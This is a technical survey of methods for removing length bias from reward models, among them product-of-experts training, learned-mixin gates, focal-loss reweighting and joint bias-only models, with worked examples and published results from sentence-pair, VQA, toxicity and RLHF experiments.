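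A length-only model is rarely so confident. On WebGPT, where the longer response won 55.7% of the time, the model's coefficient is 0.23, which gives an initial weight of 0.443 to pairs that the longer response won and 0.557 to the others. This difference is enough to remove the initial pull towards length. In 100 pairs under ordinary training, the total initial weight is 55.7 × 0.5 = 27.9 for pairs that favour the longer response and 22.2 for pairs that favour the shorter one. With the product of experts, both totals are 24.7.

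Fitting the length-only model means finding the coefficient at which the two pulls cancel, so the balance is exact. It holds only while the main model's score differences are zero. As the main model learns to recognise quality, the weights shift, and the length coefficient can start to change again.

### Conditional independence

Clark and colleagues gave a probabilistic justification for the product in 2019. For a preference pair, let A be one of the two responses, chosen at random. Let c be the outcome (A wins or loses), b the cue (the difference in length), and z everything else about the pair. The main model should compute P(c | z), the probability of the outcome given everything except the cue. It can't be trained directly, because any input that contains a response's content also reveals its length.

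The derivation starts with Bayes' rule, with z held fixed throughout:

P(c | b, z) ∝ P(c | z) · P(b | c, z)

The next step assumes that b and z are independent once c is known, so P(b | c, z) becomes P(b | c). A second use of Bayes' rule replaces P(b | c) with P(c | b) / P(c), up to a factor that does not depend on c:

P(c | b, z) ∝ P(c | z) · P(c | b) / P(c)

The bias-only model supplies P(c | b). If the product matches the labels, the main model has to supply the remaining factor, P(c | z).

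Ordinary classification has to account for the class prior P(c) when some labels are more common than others. Clark and colleagues ignored it for reasons specific to each dataset, such as equally common classes. For preference pairs, the prior drops out because A is a random member of the pair and so wins half the time, and dividing the values for both outcomes by ½ has no effect after rescaling. Always listing the preferred response first doesn't change the loss either, because swapping the responses reverses both the label and the sign of the two score differences.

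The independence assumption is much harder to satisfy. It requires that, once we know which response won, the difference in length gives no further information about the other differences between the responses. For example, answers about resetting a router violate it if longer answers tend to include a step that shorter ones omit, because the longer answers are then more likely to contain the step even among the winners.

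Clark and colleagues concede that the assumption will often be too strong, and they tested what happens when it fails. They added a token to the start of the second sentence in a three-way sentence-pair task. In 80% of the training examples, the token matched the correct label nine times out of ten, and in the rest it was random. A second token, at the end of the sentence, marked which of these two groups the example belonged to. The bias-only model received only the first token, so it gave that token the same weight in both groups.

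The main model's input included the marker, and the model learned to cancel the bias-only model's prediction where the first token was random. When tested alone on such examples, it gave the label suggested by the token an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would give it 33%. It therefore treated the token as evidence against that label when it should have ignored the token. Training with the product still raised accuracy on test data with random tokens from 63.2% to 71.9%, compared with 78.9% for a model trained on random tokens from the start.

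### A worked example of overcorrection

The same thing happens with length and quality. Let Q be +1 if response A is better than the other response and −1 if it is worse. Let L be +1 if A is longer and −1 if it is shorter. Suppose the better response is also the longer one in 75% of pairs, and the labellers' true log-odds of preferring A are

1.0 · Q + 0.5 · L

The labellers thus care about quality and also have a bias towards length worth 0.5. The ideal main model would learn Q alone.

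Developers first fit the length-only model. The longer response is better in 75% of cases and wins those with probability σ(1.5) = 0.818. In the other 25% it is worse and wins with probability σ(−0.5) = 0.378. The longer response therefore wins 0.75 × 0.818 + 0.25 × 0.378 = 70.8% of the time, which gives the length-only model a coefficient of log(0.708 / 0.292) = 0.88. The true length bias is 0.5, and the other 0.38 comes from the correlation between length and quality.

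The developers then freeze the length-only model and train the main model on the sum. The sum fits best when it equals the true log-odds, so the main model converges to

Q + 0.5 · L − 0.88 · L = Q − 0.38 · L

The main reward model penalises length, although the labellers favour it and the ideal reward would ignore it. The calibration step described earlier would not help, because the bias-only model here is already perfectly calibrated.

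Held-out accuracy does not reveal the problem. The ordinary reward, Q + 0.5L, and the overcorrected reward, Q − 0.38L, both rank the better response first in every pair, and both agree with the labels 76.9% of the time. The difference appears in policy optimisation. If two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference model, but one is longer, then with β = 0.1 a policy trained on the ordinary reward becomes e^5, or about 148, times as likely to write the longer one. A policy trained on the overcorrected reward becomes about 46 times as likely to write the shorter one.

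When the difference in quality is smaller, the ranking can change too. Xiong and colleagues prove that the main model departs from the best available prediction exactly when the bias-only model gives that prediction more probability than the full evidence supports. Suppose A is longer and only slightly better, so quality contributes 0.3 instead of 1.0. The true probability that A wins is σ(0.8) = 0.69, but the length-only model gives it 0.71. The main model's score difference is then 0.8 − 0.88 = −0.08, so it prefers the worse response.

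The size of the error depends on how often the better response is also the longer one:

| Better response is longer | Longer response wins | Length-only coefficient | Length coefficient in the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of pairs | 59.8% | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| 56% | 62.2% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 65% | 66.4% | 0.68 | −0.18 |
| 75% | 70.8% | 0.88 | −0.38 |
| 90% | 77.4% | 1.23 | −0.73 |

The correction is exact only when the better response is longer in about 56% of pairs. Length and quality are then independent given the label, as the derivation requires. At 50%, length and quality are unrelated, but the main model keeps some length bias because a logistic regression that omits a strong predictor, here quality, underestimates the other coefficients. If the better response were always longer, the length-only coefficient would be 1.5, and the main model's score difference would be zero on every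 training pair. The comparisons in *JudgmentBench* come close to this case.

Developers can soften the correction by multiplying Δb by a constant below 1. In the 75% case, a constant of 0.57 would give the exact correction, but finding it requires knowing the true length bias. Sanh and colleagues instead add the ordinary loss to the product loss. In the example, an equal mixture would leave the main model with roughly 1.04Q + 0.08L, which is close to ideal only because two errors offset each other. In their experiments, the mixture was less robust than the product loss alone but more accurate on ordinary data. On MNLI, a standard sentence-pair dataset, accuracy was 84.5% with ordinary training, 81.4% with the product and 83.3% with the mixture. On pairs that share many words but where the first sentence doesn't entail the second, accuracy was 26.7%, 56.4% and 41.4%, respectively.

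### Fitting the residual in two stages

He et al. measured how much useful signal the main model loses when the bias-only model is too capable. They trained three bias-only classifiers on MNLI. One used only the second sentence, one used both sentences as unordered bags of words, and one used handcrafted features, chiefly word overlap, negation and the difference in length. They then froze each classifier in turn and trained larger models on its residual.

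The main models included BERT and a smaller attention model that ignores word order. The last column gives BERT's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for non-entailment in the three parts of HANS. HANS is a test set built so that word overlap is a misleading cue.

| Bias-only classifier | Its own accuracy | BERT's accuracy | Attention model's accuracy | BERT on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
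| None | – | 84.5 | 72.2 | 7.8 / 0.4 / 11.9 |
| Second sentence only | 52.5 | 84.3 | 68.6 | 79.8 / 23.7 / 40.8 |
| Bag of words | 66.1 | 82.1 | 56.3 | 75.2 / 29.5 / 40.3 |
| Handcrafted features | 65.4 | 81.7 | 58.8 | 70.9 / 41.2 / 61.0 |

All three classifiers made BERT much less dependent on word overlap. The two stronger ones lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by two to three points, but lowered the attention model's by 13 to 16. He and colleagues explain that the attention model is essentially a bag-of-words model itself, so it could learn little that the bag-of-words classifier had not already captured. BERT could find other ways to solve the same examples. This suggests that the main reward model should be able to represent far more than the bias-only model.

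In the same comparison, reducing an example's weight worked better than removing it. When He and colleagues deleted every training example that the bag-of-words bias-only classifier got right, BERT's accuracy fell to 54.9%, compared with 82.1% for residual fitting. The main model can still learn from examples that a shallow classifier gets right. Reducing their weight makes the gradients smaller, which slows training, so they trained BERT for eight epochs instead of four, and the other models for 80 instead of 30.

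If the bias-only model predicts every training label with near certainty, the gradient vanishes and the main model learns nothing. He et al. point out that developers then need more data, because no loss function can separate the bias cue from the task.

### Training both models at once

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues avoid the separate first stage. In each training step they compute two losses, which in the notation for preference pairs are

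bias-only loss: −log σ(Δb)

combined loss: −log σ(Δm + Δb)

The bias-only loss trains the bias-only model, and the combined loss trains the main model. In their sentence-pair system, the bias-only model can be a small classifier on top of the main model's sentence encoder. They therefore stop the gradient of the bias-only loss before it reaches the encoder. Otherwise, that loss would train the shared encoder to represent the cue more clearly.

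In this formulation, the combined loss does not train the bias-only model, which therefore learns to predict the labels by itself, as in two-stage training. Training the models at the same time saves a step, but it doesn't prevent overcorrection. In the worked example, the bias-only model's length coefficient would still approach 0.88, and the main model would still approach Q − 0.38L.

The published results fit this. With BERT and similar word-overlap features, the two-stage product of Clark and colleagues reached 67.9% on HANS and 83.0% on MNLI, and the joint version reached 66.3% and 84.2%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues call the results similar and say the advantage of their joint method is convenience.

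They also propose the debiased focal loss, which multiplies the main model's ordinary loss by (1 − σ(Δb))^γ. The exponent γ, 2 by default, sets how strongly the bias-only model reduces an example's weight. This loss scored 69.3% on HANS, better than the product. For preference pairs, however, the default would be risky, because this weighting subtracts γ · Δb from the log-odds that the main model learns. With γ = 1 the worked example again ends at Q − 0.38L, but with γ = 2 it ends at Q − 1.27L, and the main model prefers a shorter, worse response to a longer, better one.

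For data with several cues, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train a separate bias-only model for each cue and add them all to the sum. Protecting BERT against two shortcuts at once gave nearly the same gain on each shortcut as protecting it against that shortcut alone. Overlapping cues are a problem for this approach because each bias-only model captures their shared effect. For example, a Markdown-only model fitted to Arena's votes already captures some of the effect of length. Adding a separately fitted length-only model would count that part twice, and the main model would learn to penalise lists. Fitting one bias-only model to all the overlapping cues together is safer.

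### A split that the labels do not determine

Suppose instead that the combined loss trains both models. In the worked example, let the main model's length coefficient be a and the bias-only model's be d. The sum of the two models is then Q + (a + d) · L, and the loss is lowest whenever a + d = 0.5. The bias-only model could account for the whole length bias (a = 0, d = 0.5), or the main model could (a = 0.5, d = 0). For any given pair, both solutions predict the same preference probability, so no amount of preference data can distinguish them. The difference matters because developers keep only the main model after training, and a determines its length bias.

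| Training scheme | What trains the bias-only model | Length coefficients at the optimum: bias-only / main |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | Its own loss, then frozen | 0.88 / −0.38 |
| Joint, with separate losses | Its own loss | 0.88 / −0.38 |
| Joint, with one loss | The combined loss | Any two that add up to 0.5 |
| Joint, with a small extra loss | The combined loss plus a fraction of its own | 0.88 / −0.38 |

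The last row resembles the 2020 mixed-capacity ensemble of Clark and colleagues, without its independence step. The extra loss keeps the bias-only model from contributing nothing, but even a tiny fraction of it brings back the overcorrection if training runs to the optimum. Every value of d gives the same combined loss, so the optimum is where the extra loss is lowest, at d = 0.88.

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves a general version of this result. It adds a bias term to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The term covers a chosen attribute, such as length, and sits inside the Bradley-Terry sigmoid, with one coefficient for each annotator. If the annotators judged enough pairs in common, the labels determine how much more biased one annotator is than another, but not the average bias. Raising every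 annotator's coefficient by the same amount and lowering the reward for the attribute to match leaves every predicted judgment unchanged. The labels therefore cannot be used to distinguish an attribute that deserves reward from one that every annotator is biased towards.

The labels don't determine how the length bias is split between the two models. The split depends on the training process, and learning speed has a large influence. In the worked example, a and d always receive the same gradient. If both start at zero and learn at the same rate under gradient descent, each ends at 0.25, and the main model keeps half of the length bias. If the bias-only model learns three times as fast, it ends at 0.375 and the main model keeps 0.125. Ferrara and colleagues found a similar effect among versions of their method. With a free coefficient for each of m annotators, the average bias moves exactly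 m times more slowly than it does with a single shared parameter, because each coefficient is trained only on its own annotator's judgments.

A fast bias-only model has another advantage in joint training, where its length coefficient d can still be corrected. While the main model has not yet learned quality, Q, d rises towards 0.88, as in two-stage training. Once the main model learns Q, the combined loss moves d back towards 0.5. If the bias-only model is frozen, d cannot fall back, so it still includes some of the effect of quality.

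Ferrara and colleagues' experiment with real annotators shows this pattern. They used 30,847 judgments from MultiPref, a dataset that records who made each judgment, and counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. The length coefficient was 0.99 when fitted separately, as in two-stage training, but settled between 0.77 and 0.81 when trained jointly with a half-billion-parameter policy. It reached the same value whether it started at zero or at the separate estimate, as expected if the coefficient adapts much faster than the policy.

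The jointly trained bias term removed about half of the extra length that DPO added. Responses averaged 289 tokens before preference training, 385 after DPO, and 335 to 341 with the bias term. To check for overcorrection, Ferrara and colleagues measured how accurately the policy's implicit reward predicted held-out labels for pairs of responses that differed in length and for pairs that did not. A reward that favours length is more accurate on the first kind of pair, and one that penalises length is less accurate. The DPO reward was 12.6 percentage points more accurate on pairs that differed in length, compared with 0 to 2 points with the bias term. A fixed length penalty shortened responses more, but its reward was 4 points less accurate on those pairs, a sign of overcorrection. These results come from policies trained directly on preferences, and they did not test the bias term in a separate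 reward model.

Capacity also affects the split. A small language model trained on the combined loss can learn parts of quality as well as length, and the labels do not determine that split either. Developers can choose it deliberately, rather than leave it to training, by penalizing correlation between the main model's score and length. Ferrara and colleagues instead let developers set a target, such as how often the policy's responses should show the attribute, and then search for the offset that achieves it. They call the choice of target a normative decision.

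## Weighting the bias-only model example by example

The product of experts gives the bias-only model the same weight on every pair, but length can be a reliable cue for some prompts and a useless one for others. Suppose half the prompts in a dataset ask for a long essay and half ask a yes-or-no question. Among pairs of equally good responses, the longer one wins 75% of the time for essays and 50% of the time for yes-or-no questions, so the true log-odds in favour of the longer response are 1.10 and 0. A length-only model has no access to the prompt, so it learns the average, 62.5%, which gives it a coefficient of 0.51.

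The main model has access to the prompt, so it learns the difference in each case. Its length coefficient is 1.10 − 0.51 = 0.59 for essays and 0 − 0.51 = −0.51 for yes-or-no questions. It still rewards length in essays but penalises it in yes-or-no answers, where the labellers had no preference about length. With β = 0.1, a policy trained on this reward would become about 165 times as likely to write the shorter of two equally good answers to a yes-or-no question.

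Clark and colleagues produced the same error in 2019 with their added tokens. Their remedy, *learned-mixin*, lets the weight of the bias-only model vary by example.

### The gate

Learned-mixin multiplies the bias-only model's log-probabilities by a learned weight g(x), the *gate*:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) · log b)

Here p and b are the class probabilities from the main model and the bias-only model, and the training loss applies to the combined prediction p̂. The gate is

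g(x) = softplus(w · h), with softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z)

The vector h is the output of the main model's last hidden layer for the example. Training updates w along with the main model's other parameters and leaves the bias-only model frozen. A gate of 1 gives the plain product, and a gate of 0 gives ordinary training. The gate has no upper limit.

Softplus is always positive, so the model can't reverse the bias with a negative weight. If the gate for essays could be −2, the bias-only term would contribute −1.02, and the main model would need a length coefficient of 2.12 to fit the labels. Developers would then keep a reward model with almost twice the length bias that ordinary training produces. With a non-negative gate and a bias-only model that favours length, the main model's length coefficient at the optimum can't exceed the one from ordinary training.

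### Results on synthetic cues

Clark and colleagues compared the methods on three altered versions of MNLI, each with a token added to the start of the second sentence. In the Indicator version, the token matches the correct label in 80% of training examples. In the Excluder version, it matches in only 3%, so it usually rules out one of the three labels. In the Dependent version, described earlier, a second token marks the examples where the first is random. The table gives accuracy on test data with random tokens. Reweighting is the debiased focal loss with γ = 1, which gives less weight to examples that the bias-only model gets right.

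| Training method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Reweighting | 75.4 | 70.4 | 69.8 |
| Product of experts | 76.3 | 77.3 | 71.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| Trained on random tokens | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

Learned-mixin did about as well as the product on the first two versions and four points better on the Dependent one. On that version, it gave the label suggested by a random token an average probability of 34.5%, close to the correct 33%. The product gave that label 22.5%. Learned-mixin's gate was 0.00 on examples where the marker showed that the token was random, and it averaged 1.91 on the others.

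A gate above 1 makes sense in this test. The bias-only model has no access to the marker, so if it is calibrated, it gives the suggested label a probability of about 79% on every example. Where the token is informative, the suggested label is right 90% of the time. A gate of about 1.45 would raise the model's 79% to 90%, and the learned gate was somewhat higher.

The main model relied little on the cue. When the test tokens changed from informative to random, its accuracy fell only from 77.7% to 75.8%. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 71.9% with the product of experts and from 87.9% to 63.2% with ordinary training.

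The gate also helped on questions about images. In VQA-CP, the typical answers to each type of question differ between the training and test data. Accuracy was 39.2% with ordinary training, 39.9% with the product and 48.7% with learned-mixin. The bias-only model received only the question type. For "Is this a…?", its top answer was "no". The gate was 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?" and 0.00 for "Is this a photo or painting?", which can't be answered with "no".

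### Gate collapse and the entropy penalty

Freezing the bias-only model was supposed to settle how the two models divide the length bias, but the gate makes the division uncertain again. In the example with essays and yes-or-no questions, any non-negative gate fits the labels, as long as the main model makes up the difference:

| Gate for essays / yes-or-no questions | Main model's length coefficient: essays | Main model's length coefficient: yes-or-no |
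|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 (same as ordinary training) | 1.10 | 0 |
| 1 / 1 (plain product) | 0.59 | −0.51 |
| 2.15 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 / 4 | −0.94 | −2.04 |

The labels give no reason to prefer the third row to the first, as in joint training with a single loss. In the first row, the gate has collapsed, so the bias-only model has no effect and the main model has absorbed the whole cue.

Clark and colleagues found this collapse in two reading-comprehension tasks. In Adversarial SQuAD, each test passage contains an extra sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. With one of their bias-only models, the average gate was 0.13, and the main model's F1 score was 42.3, compared with 42.5 for ordinary training and 47.2 for the product. In TriviaQA-CP, they kept all location questions out of the training data and tested on them. The average gate was 0.25, and accuracy was the same as with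 ordinary training.

A collapsed gate is also slow to recover, because the gradient that reaches w shrinks as the gate approaches zero. The slope of softplus is 1 − e^(−g), where g is the gate's value, so it falls from 0.5 at g = 0.69 to 0.12 at g = 0.13.

To prevent collapse, Clark and colleagues add an entropy penalty to the loss:

λ · H(softmax(g(x) · log b)), with H(z) = −Σ zⱼ log zⱼ

A gate of zero makes the gated bias-only prediction uniform, which maximizes the entropy H. The penalty therefore pushes the gate up, and λ controls the penalty's strength. The penalty raised the average gate from 0.13 to 5.16 on Adversarial SQuAD and from 0.25 to 5.01 on TriviaQA-CP. The F1 score on Adversarial SQuAD rose to 51.8, but the score on ordinary SQuAD questions fell from 80.4 to 75.9. On VQA-CP, accuracy rose from 48.7% to 52.1% with the penalty.

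The penalty can raise the gate on examples where it should stay at zero. For the question "What kind of birds are in the picture?", the bias-only model's top answer was "pizza", because its only input was the question's opening words, "What kind of". The gate was 0.00 without the penalty and 1.89 with it.

In preference learning, this would lead to overcorrection. The model fits the labels equally well at every gate in the table, so fitting them does not counteract the penalty, and even a small λ pushes the gate ever higher. The main model then has to penalise length more and more to offset the growing bias-only term. Training may stop before the gate grows very large, but the optimum lies in that direction. A large gate has the same effect as the overconfident bias-only models that Xiong and colleagues found harmful. For example, a gate of 5 turns a probability of 0.6 for the longer response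 into 0.88.

Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the penalty's λ on the test sets, because they had no development sets with a suitable shift in the data. The chosen values ranged from 0.005 to 2. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) lists learned-mixin among the methods affected by this practice and explains why it matters on VQA-CP. For a given type of question, answers common in training are rare in the test set, and vice versa. A model therefore gains accuracy by avoiding the common training answers, whether or not it makes better use of the image. Even a baseline that answered at random beat the best published methods on some types of question. Some of the gain from the entropy penalty may therefore come from overcorrection that this test set rewards.

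Developers of reward models would have the same problem if they tuned λ only on pairs where the shorter response is better, because a main model that penalises length does well on those. The tuning set should also contain pairs where the longer response is better, and the final test should use different pairs. Clark and colleagues did use separate development sets in their 2020 work on mixed-capacity ensembles, and used the same setting for all tasks.

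### A gate for preference pairs

No published work appears to train a reward model with learned-mixin. Among the closest methods, *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small model of the length bias but uses a correlation penalty instead of a gate. The analysis below is therefore derived from Clark and colleagues' formula and has not been tested experimentally.

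A preference pair has two outcomes. Under the main model, the log-probabilities of these outcomes differ by Δm, and under the bias-only model they differ by Δb. Learned-mixin therefore becomes

P = σ(Δm + g · Δb)

The simplest choice is a gate that depends only on the prompt. Writing m and b for the two models' scores, the sum is then the difference between two combined scores of the form

m(x, y) + g(x) · b(x, y)

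so it is still a valid Bradley-Terry model. In a language model that processes text from left to right, the hidden state at the last token of the prompt cannot depend on the response, so it can serve as h.

A gate that also receives the responses must have the same value whichever response comes first. Suppose Δm is 0 and the length-only model favours the longer response by 0.51. If the gate is 2 when the longer response comes first and 1 when it comes second, the longer response wins with a probability of 0.74 in the first order and 0.63 in the second. The probabilities that each response beats the other when it comes first add up to 1.11 instead of 1. Computing the gate from the sum of the two responses' hidden vectors avoids this, because the sum is the same in either order.

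Even a symmetric gate can make the combined model inconsistent across three responses. Let A be longer than B and B longer than C, with Δb equal to 1 for each step. If the gate is 1 for A against B and for B against C, but 0 for A against C, the combined model ranks A above B and B above C but ties A with C. No set of scores can produce these preferences. Developers could still train this way, since they keep only the main model, which assigns ordinary scores.

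The greater danger is that a gate that takes the responses as input may learn about quality. The slope of the loss with respect to the gate is −(1 − P) · Δb, so training raises the gate on pairs where the bias-only model is right and lowers it where that model is wrong. A prompt-only gate can learn only which prompts make length a good predictor. A gate that also receives two answers about resetting a router could learn to be large when the longer answer adds a necessary step and close to zero when it adds padding. The bias-only term would then reward the extra step, and developers would lose what the gate had learned about quality when they discarded the term. Clark and colleagues compute their gate from the whole example, so copying their design would carry this risk.

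A prompt-only gate still cannot determine which preferences for length are legitimate. In the example, a gate of 2.15 for essays leaves the main model with no length preference on those prompts, but someone who asks for a 1,500-word essay has good reason to prefer 1,500 words to 300. Because the gate depends on how well length predicts the label, it can remove the most length preference where length is part of the request. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps a length reward in the final score and weights it according to the prompt.

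Labellers may instead prefer short answers to yes-or-no questions. If the longer answer wins only 30% of the time, the true coefficient is −0.85. A non-negative gate cannot turn a bias-only model that favours length into one that favours brevity. At best, the gate falls to zero and the main model learns the whole preference for short answers, which may be what developers want.

### Learned-mixin on toxicity labels

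In preference data, unlike much sentence-pair data, the bias may lie in the labellers' own judgement. Toxicity labels have a similar problem, since annotators may judge a harmless message toxic because of its swear words or dialect.

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) applied learned-mixin to about 86,000 tweets, 32,000 of which annotators had labelled as abusive or hateful. The main model was RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model. One bias-only model counted swear words, and another also counted slurs and neutral mentions of minority identities. The false positive rate in the table is the share of non-toxic tweets that the main model flags as toxic.

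| Training | Accuracy on all tweets | False positives, tweets with swear words | False positives, tweets with neutral identity mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2 | 64.7 | 10.2 |
| Learned-mixin, swear words | 89.7 | 43.7 | 14.0 |
| Learned-mixin, longer list | 90.4 | 44.6 | 11.2 |

False positives on tweets with swear words fell by about a third, but overall accuracy also fell by four to five points. Part of that drop in accuracy may not be real, because the test labels come from the same annotation process as the training labels, and a model that shares the biases of that process scores higher on them. With the swear-word model, false positives on neutral identity mentions went up, so reducing reliance on one cue did not make the classifier fairer in general.

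Zhou and colleagues did not train separate versions for identity mentions, because bias-only models built on those words were too inaccurate. The bias-only model for neutral mentions was 63% accurate, about what a model would score by calling every tweet non-toxic. These mentions appeared in only 4.4% of the training tweets.

Learned-mixin had little effect on dialect bias. The bias-only model received the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English or another dialect. The false positive rate on tweets in African American English fell from 16.8% to 16.1%. In a separate set of tweets by authors who reported their race, the ordinary classifier flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American authors and 7.2% of those by white authors. With learned-mixin, the figures were 12.6% and 7.5%.

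Correcting the labels worked better. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3 to rewrite toxic-labelled tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewritten version non-toxic, they changed the original tweet's label. This changed 954 labels, 12% of those they considered. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average. A classifier trained on the corrected data had a false positive rate of 12.7% on tweets in African American English, and the gap between the two groups of authors narrowed from 5.4 to 3.7 points. Zhou and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and warn against using the automatic rewriting in practice.

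For preference data, the comparable step would be to have labellers re-judge pairs where length may have swayed them. The gate cannot replace this step, because it is trained on the same labels and has no independent evidence of which ones are wrong.

### Reweighting pairs with the same bias-only model

Debiased focal loss, the reweighting method described earlier, has no gate that could collapse. With γ = 1, it reached 69.2% with BERT on HANS, compared with 64.0% for learned-mixin alone and 66.2% for learned-mixin with the entropy penalty. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raised HANS accuracy to 72.0% with γ = 3, a value also chosen on the test set, but MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 82.8%. Reweighting has little effect when the bias-only model is about equally unsure of every example, as in the Excluder test. It also doesn't solve the problem of varying reliability. With γ = 1, the main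 model in the example again ends with length coefficients of 0.59 for essays and −0.51 for yes-or-no questions.

Unlike learned-mixin, reweighting has been used in reward modelling. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models that score answers to questions about images. Their bias-only model received the question and the answers but not the image. On held-out pairs from the dataset it was trained on, it was nearly as accurate as a model that also received the image, for example 85.4% against 87.1% on VLFeedback. Its accuracy stayed high when Li and colleagues balanced the test pairs by length, so it had learned more than length.

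They then trained the full reward model with extra weight on pairs that the text-only model got wrong. When the reward model was trained on one dataset and tested on another, average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5%. The text-only model is a suitable bias-only model here because the task depends on the image.

Developers can also choose the weights without a bias-only model. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, estimate how extra weight on each training pair would change a reward model's loss on different parts of RM-Bench. They then set the weights to improve performance on pairs where the better response has the plainer style, at the expense of pairs where it has the richer style. With a 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the first group and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the second. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 66.9% to 66.4%.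 The reward model was still more accurate when the better response had the richer style, so the new weights reduced its preference for length and formatting without reversing it.

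## Training both models together: the 2023 length experiment

Shen and colleagues were the first to train a reward model with a product of experts. They trained the main model and the bias-only model at the same time, then ran PPO using only the main model as the reward. The work appeared in December 2023 in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

### How the two models differ

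The main model has about 7 billion parameters and starts from an instruction-tuned language model. The bias-only model starts from the pretrained weights of the 560-million-parameter version of BLOOMZ, a multilingual language model. Each has a linear layer on top that outputs a single score.

Shen and colleagues give the bias-only model text without stating the response's length, and rely on restrictions to steer it towards length. It is smaller than the main model and has a higher learning rate, because they expect a small model that learns fast to pick up coarse patterns first. They describe this rate as typically three times that of the main model, but the learning rates they list are 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, a ratio of 1.6. In the earlier worked example with a single shared loss, a ratio of 1.6 would leave 38% of the length bias in the main model, compared with 25% at a ratio of 3. Real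 networks of different sizes won't follow these proportions exactly.

The last restriction is Gaussian noise, which Shen and colleagues add to the vectors that represent each token in the bias-only model's input. The noise obscures the meaning of the words but leaves their number unchanged. They don't report the size of the noise, which matters a great deal because independent noise partly cancels when a network combines many tokens. Averaging over 100 tokens, for example, makes the noise ten times smaller, so a model may still recognise the topic or tone of a long response.

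Shen and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies, and rm-static, an open dataset derived from it. They say they follow the joint training of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, but they print only the combined loss, with no separate loss for the bias-only model. If they used only that loss, how the two models split the length bias depends on model size, learning rate and noise rather than on the labels.

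### The printed formula

Shen and colleagues define the combined reward and the loss as follows, in the notation used so far:

r̂(x, y) = softmax(log m(x, y) + log b(x, y))

loss = −log σ(r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻))

Here m and b are the scores of the main model and the bias-only model. A linear layer produces these scores, so they can be negative, and a negative number has no real logarithm. Several of the average rewards that Shen and colleagues report are below zero.

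Treating m and b as exponentials of the scores would fix the problem with the logarithms. The softmax over the two responses would then give the preferred response the usual product probability, P = σ(Δm + Δb), and the rejected one 1 − P. But the loss would apply a second sigmoid to the difference between these probabilities, 2P − 1. Because this difference never exceeds 1, the loss could not fall below 0.31 even for a perfect model.

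The second sigmoid would also weaken the method's main mechanism. In an ordinary product of experts, a pair that the combined model gives a probability of 0.1 has 1.8 times the weight of an undecided pair. With the second sigmoid, it would have half the weight of an undecided pair, so the examples where the shortcut fails most clearly would have less influence on training. The coherent reading is that the two score differences are added and the sigmoid is applied once, which gives the loss −log σ(Δm + Δb).

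### Shorter responses after PPO

For PPO, Shen and colleagues normalised and clipped the main model's scores, set the KL coefficient to 0.05 and capped responses at 512 tokens. They trained three policies with these settings: BLOOMZ, LLaMA and Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA. The table gives the mean length of responses to 4,608 prompts from HH-RLHF and 2,304 from rm-static.

| Policy and prompts | Before PPO | Ordinary reward model | Product of experts | Share of added length removed |
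|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, HH-RLHF | 502 | 513 | 507 | 55% |
| LLaMA, HH-RLHF | 468 | 503 | 485 | 51% |
| Alpaca, HH-RLHF | 513 | 689 | 586 | 59% |
| BLOOMZ, rm-static | 494 | 517 | 501 | 70% |
| LLaMA, rm-static | 473 | 513 | 489 | 60% |
| Alpaca, rm-static | 532 | 721 | 617 | 55% |

The reported lengths are almost certainly in characters. Responses were capped at 512 tokens, so means of 689 and 721 can't be counts of tokens or words, and one sample response with a listed length of 294 has exactly 294 characters. The ordinary Alpaca policy's typical response was therefore a long paragraph.

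The product of experts removed between 50% and 70% of the length that PPO had added. It made responses shorter in all six settings, but PPO had added much length only for Alpaca. For BLOOMZ on HH-RLHF, the reduction was six characters. During training, responses kept growing under the ordinary reward model, but under the product of experts they grew slightly and then levelled off.

Some of the extra length may not have been padding. When a prompt called for killing politicians, the ordinary policy refused and then wrote more turns for both the user and the assistant, reaching 962 characters. The other policy refused in 294 characters. Shen and colleagues suspect that the ordinary policy had lost some of its ability to follow instructions. On a harmless question about morning stretches, the lengths were much closer, at 1,024 and 921 characters. The shorter answer listed five stretches briefly,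 and the longer one described three in detail.

### Correlation between reward and length

Shen and colleagues also measured how closely each reward model's scores tracked length on held-out HH-RLHF data:

| Reward model | Spearman: ordinary → product of experts | Pearson: ordinary → product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.387 → 0.235 | 0.393 → 0.299 |
| LLaMA | 0.263 → 0.242 | 0.277 → 0.221 |
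| Alpaca | 0.179 → 0.135 | 0.177 → 0.149 |

By rank correlation (Spearman), the method worked well for BLOOMZ and hardly at all for LLaMA. By linear correlation (Pearson), the reductions were more similar, ranging from 16% for Alpaca to 24% for BLOOMZ. Without repeated runs or error margins, it is hard to tell whether the method suits one model better than another. Some correlation remained in every case, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not remove length bias completely.

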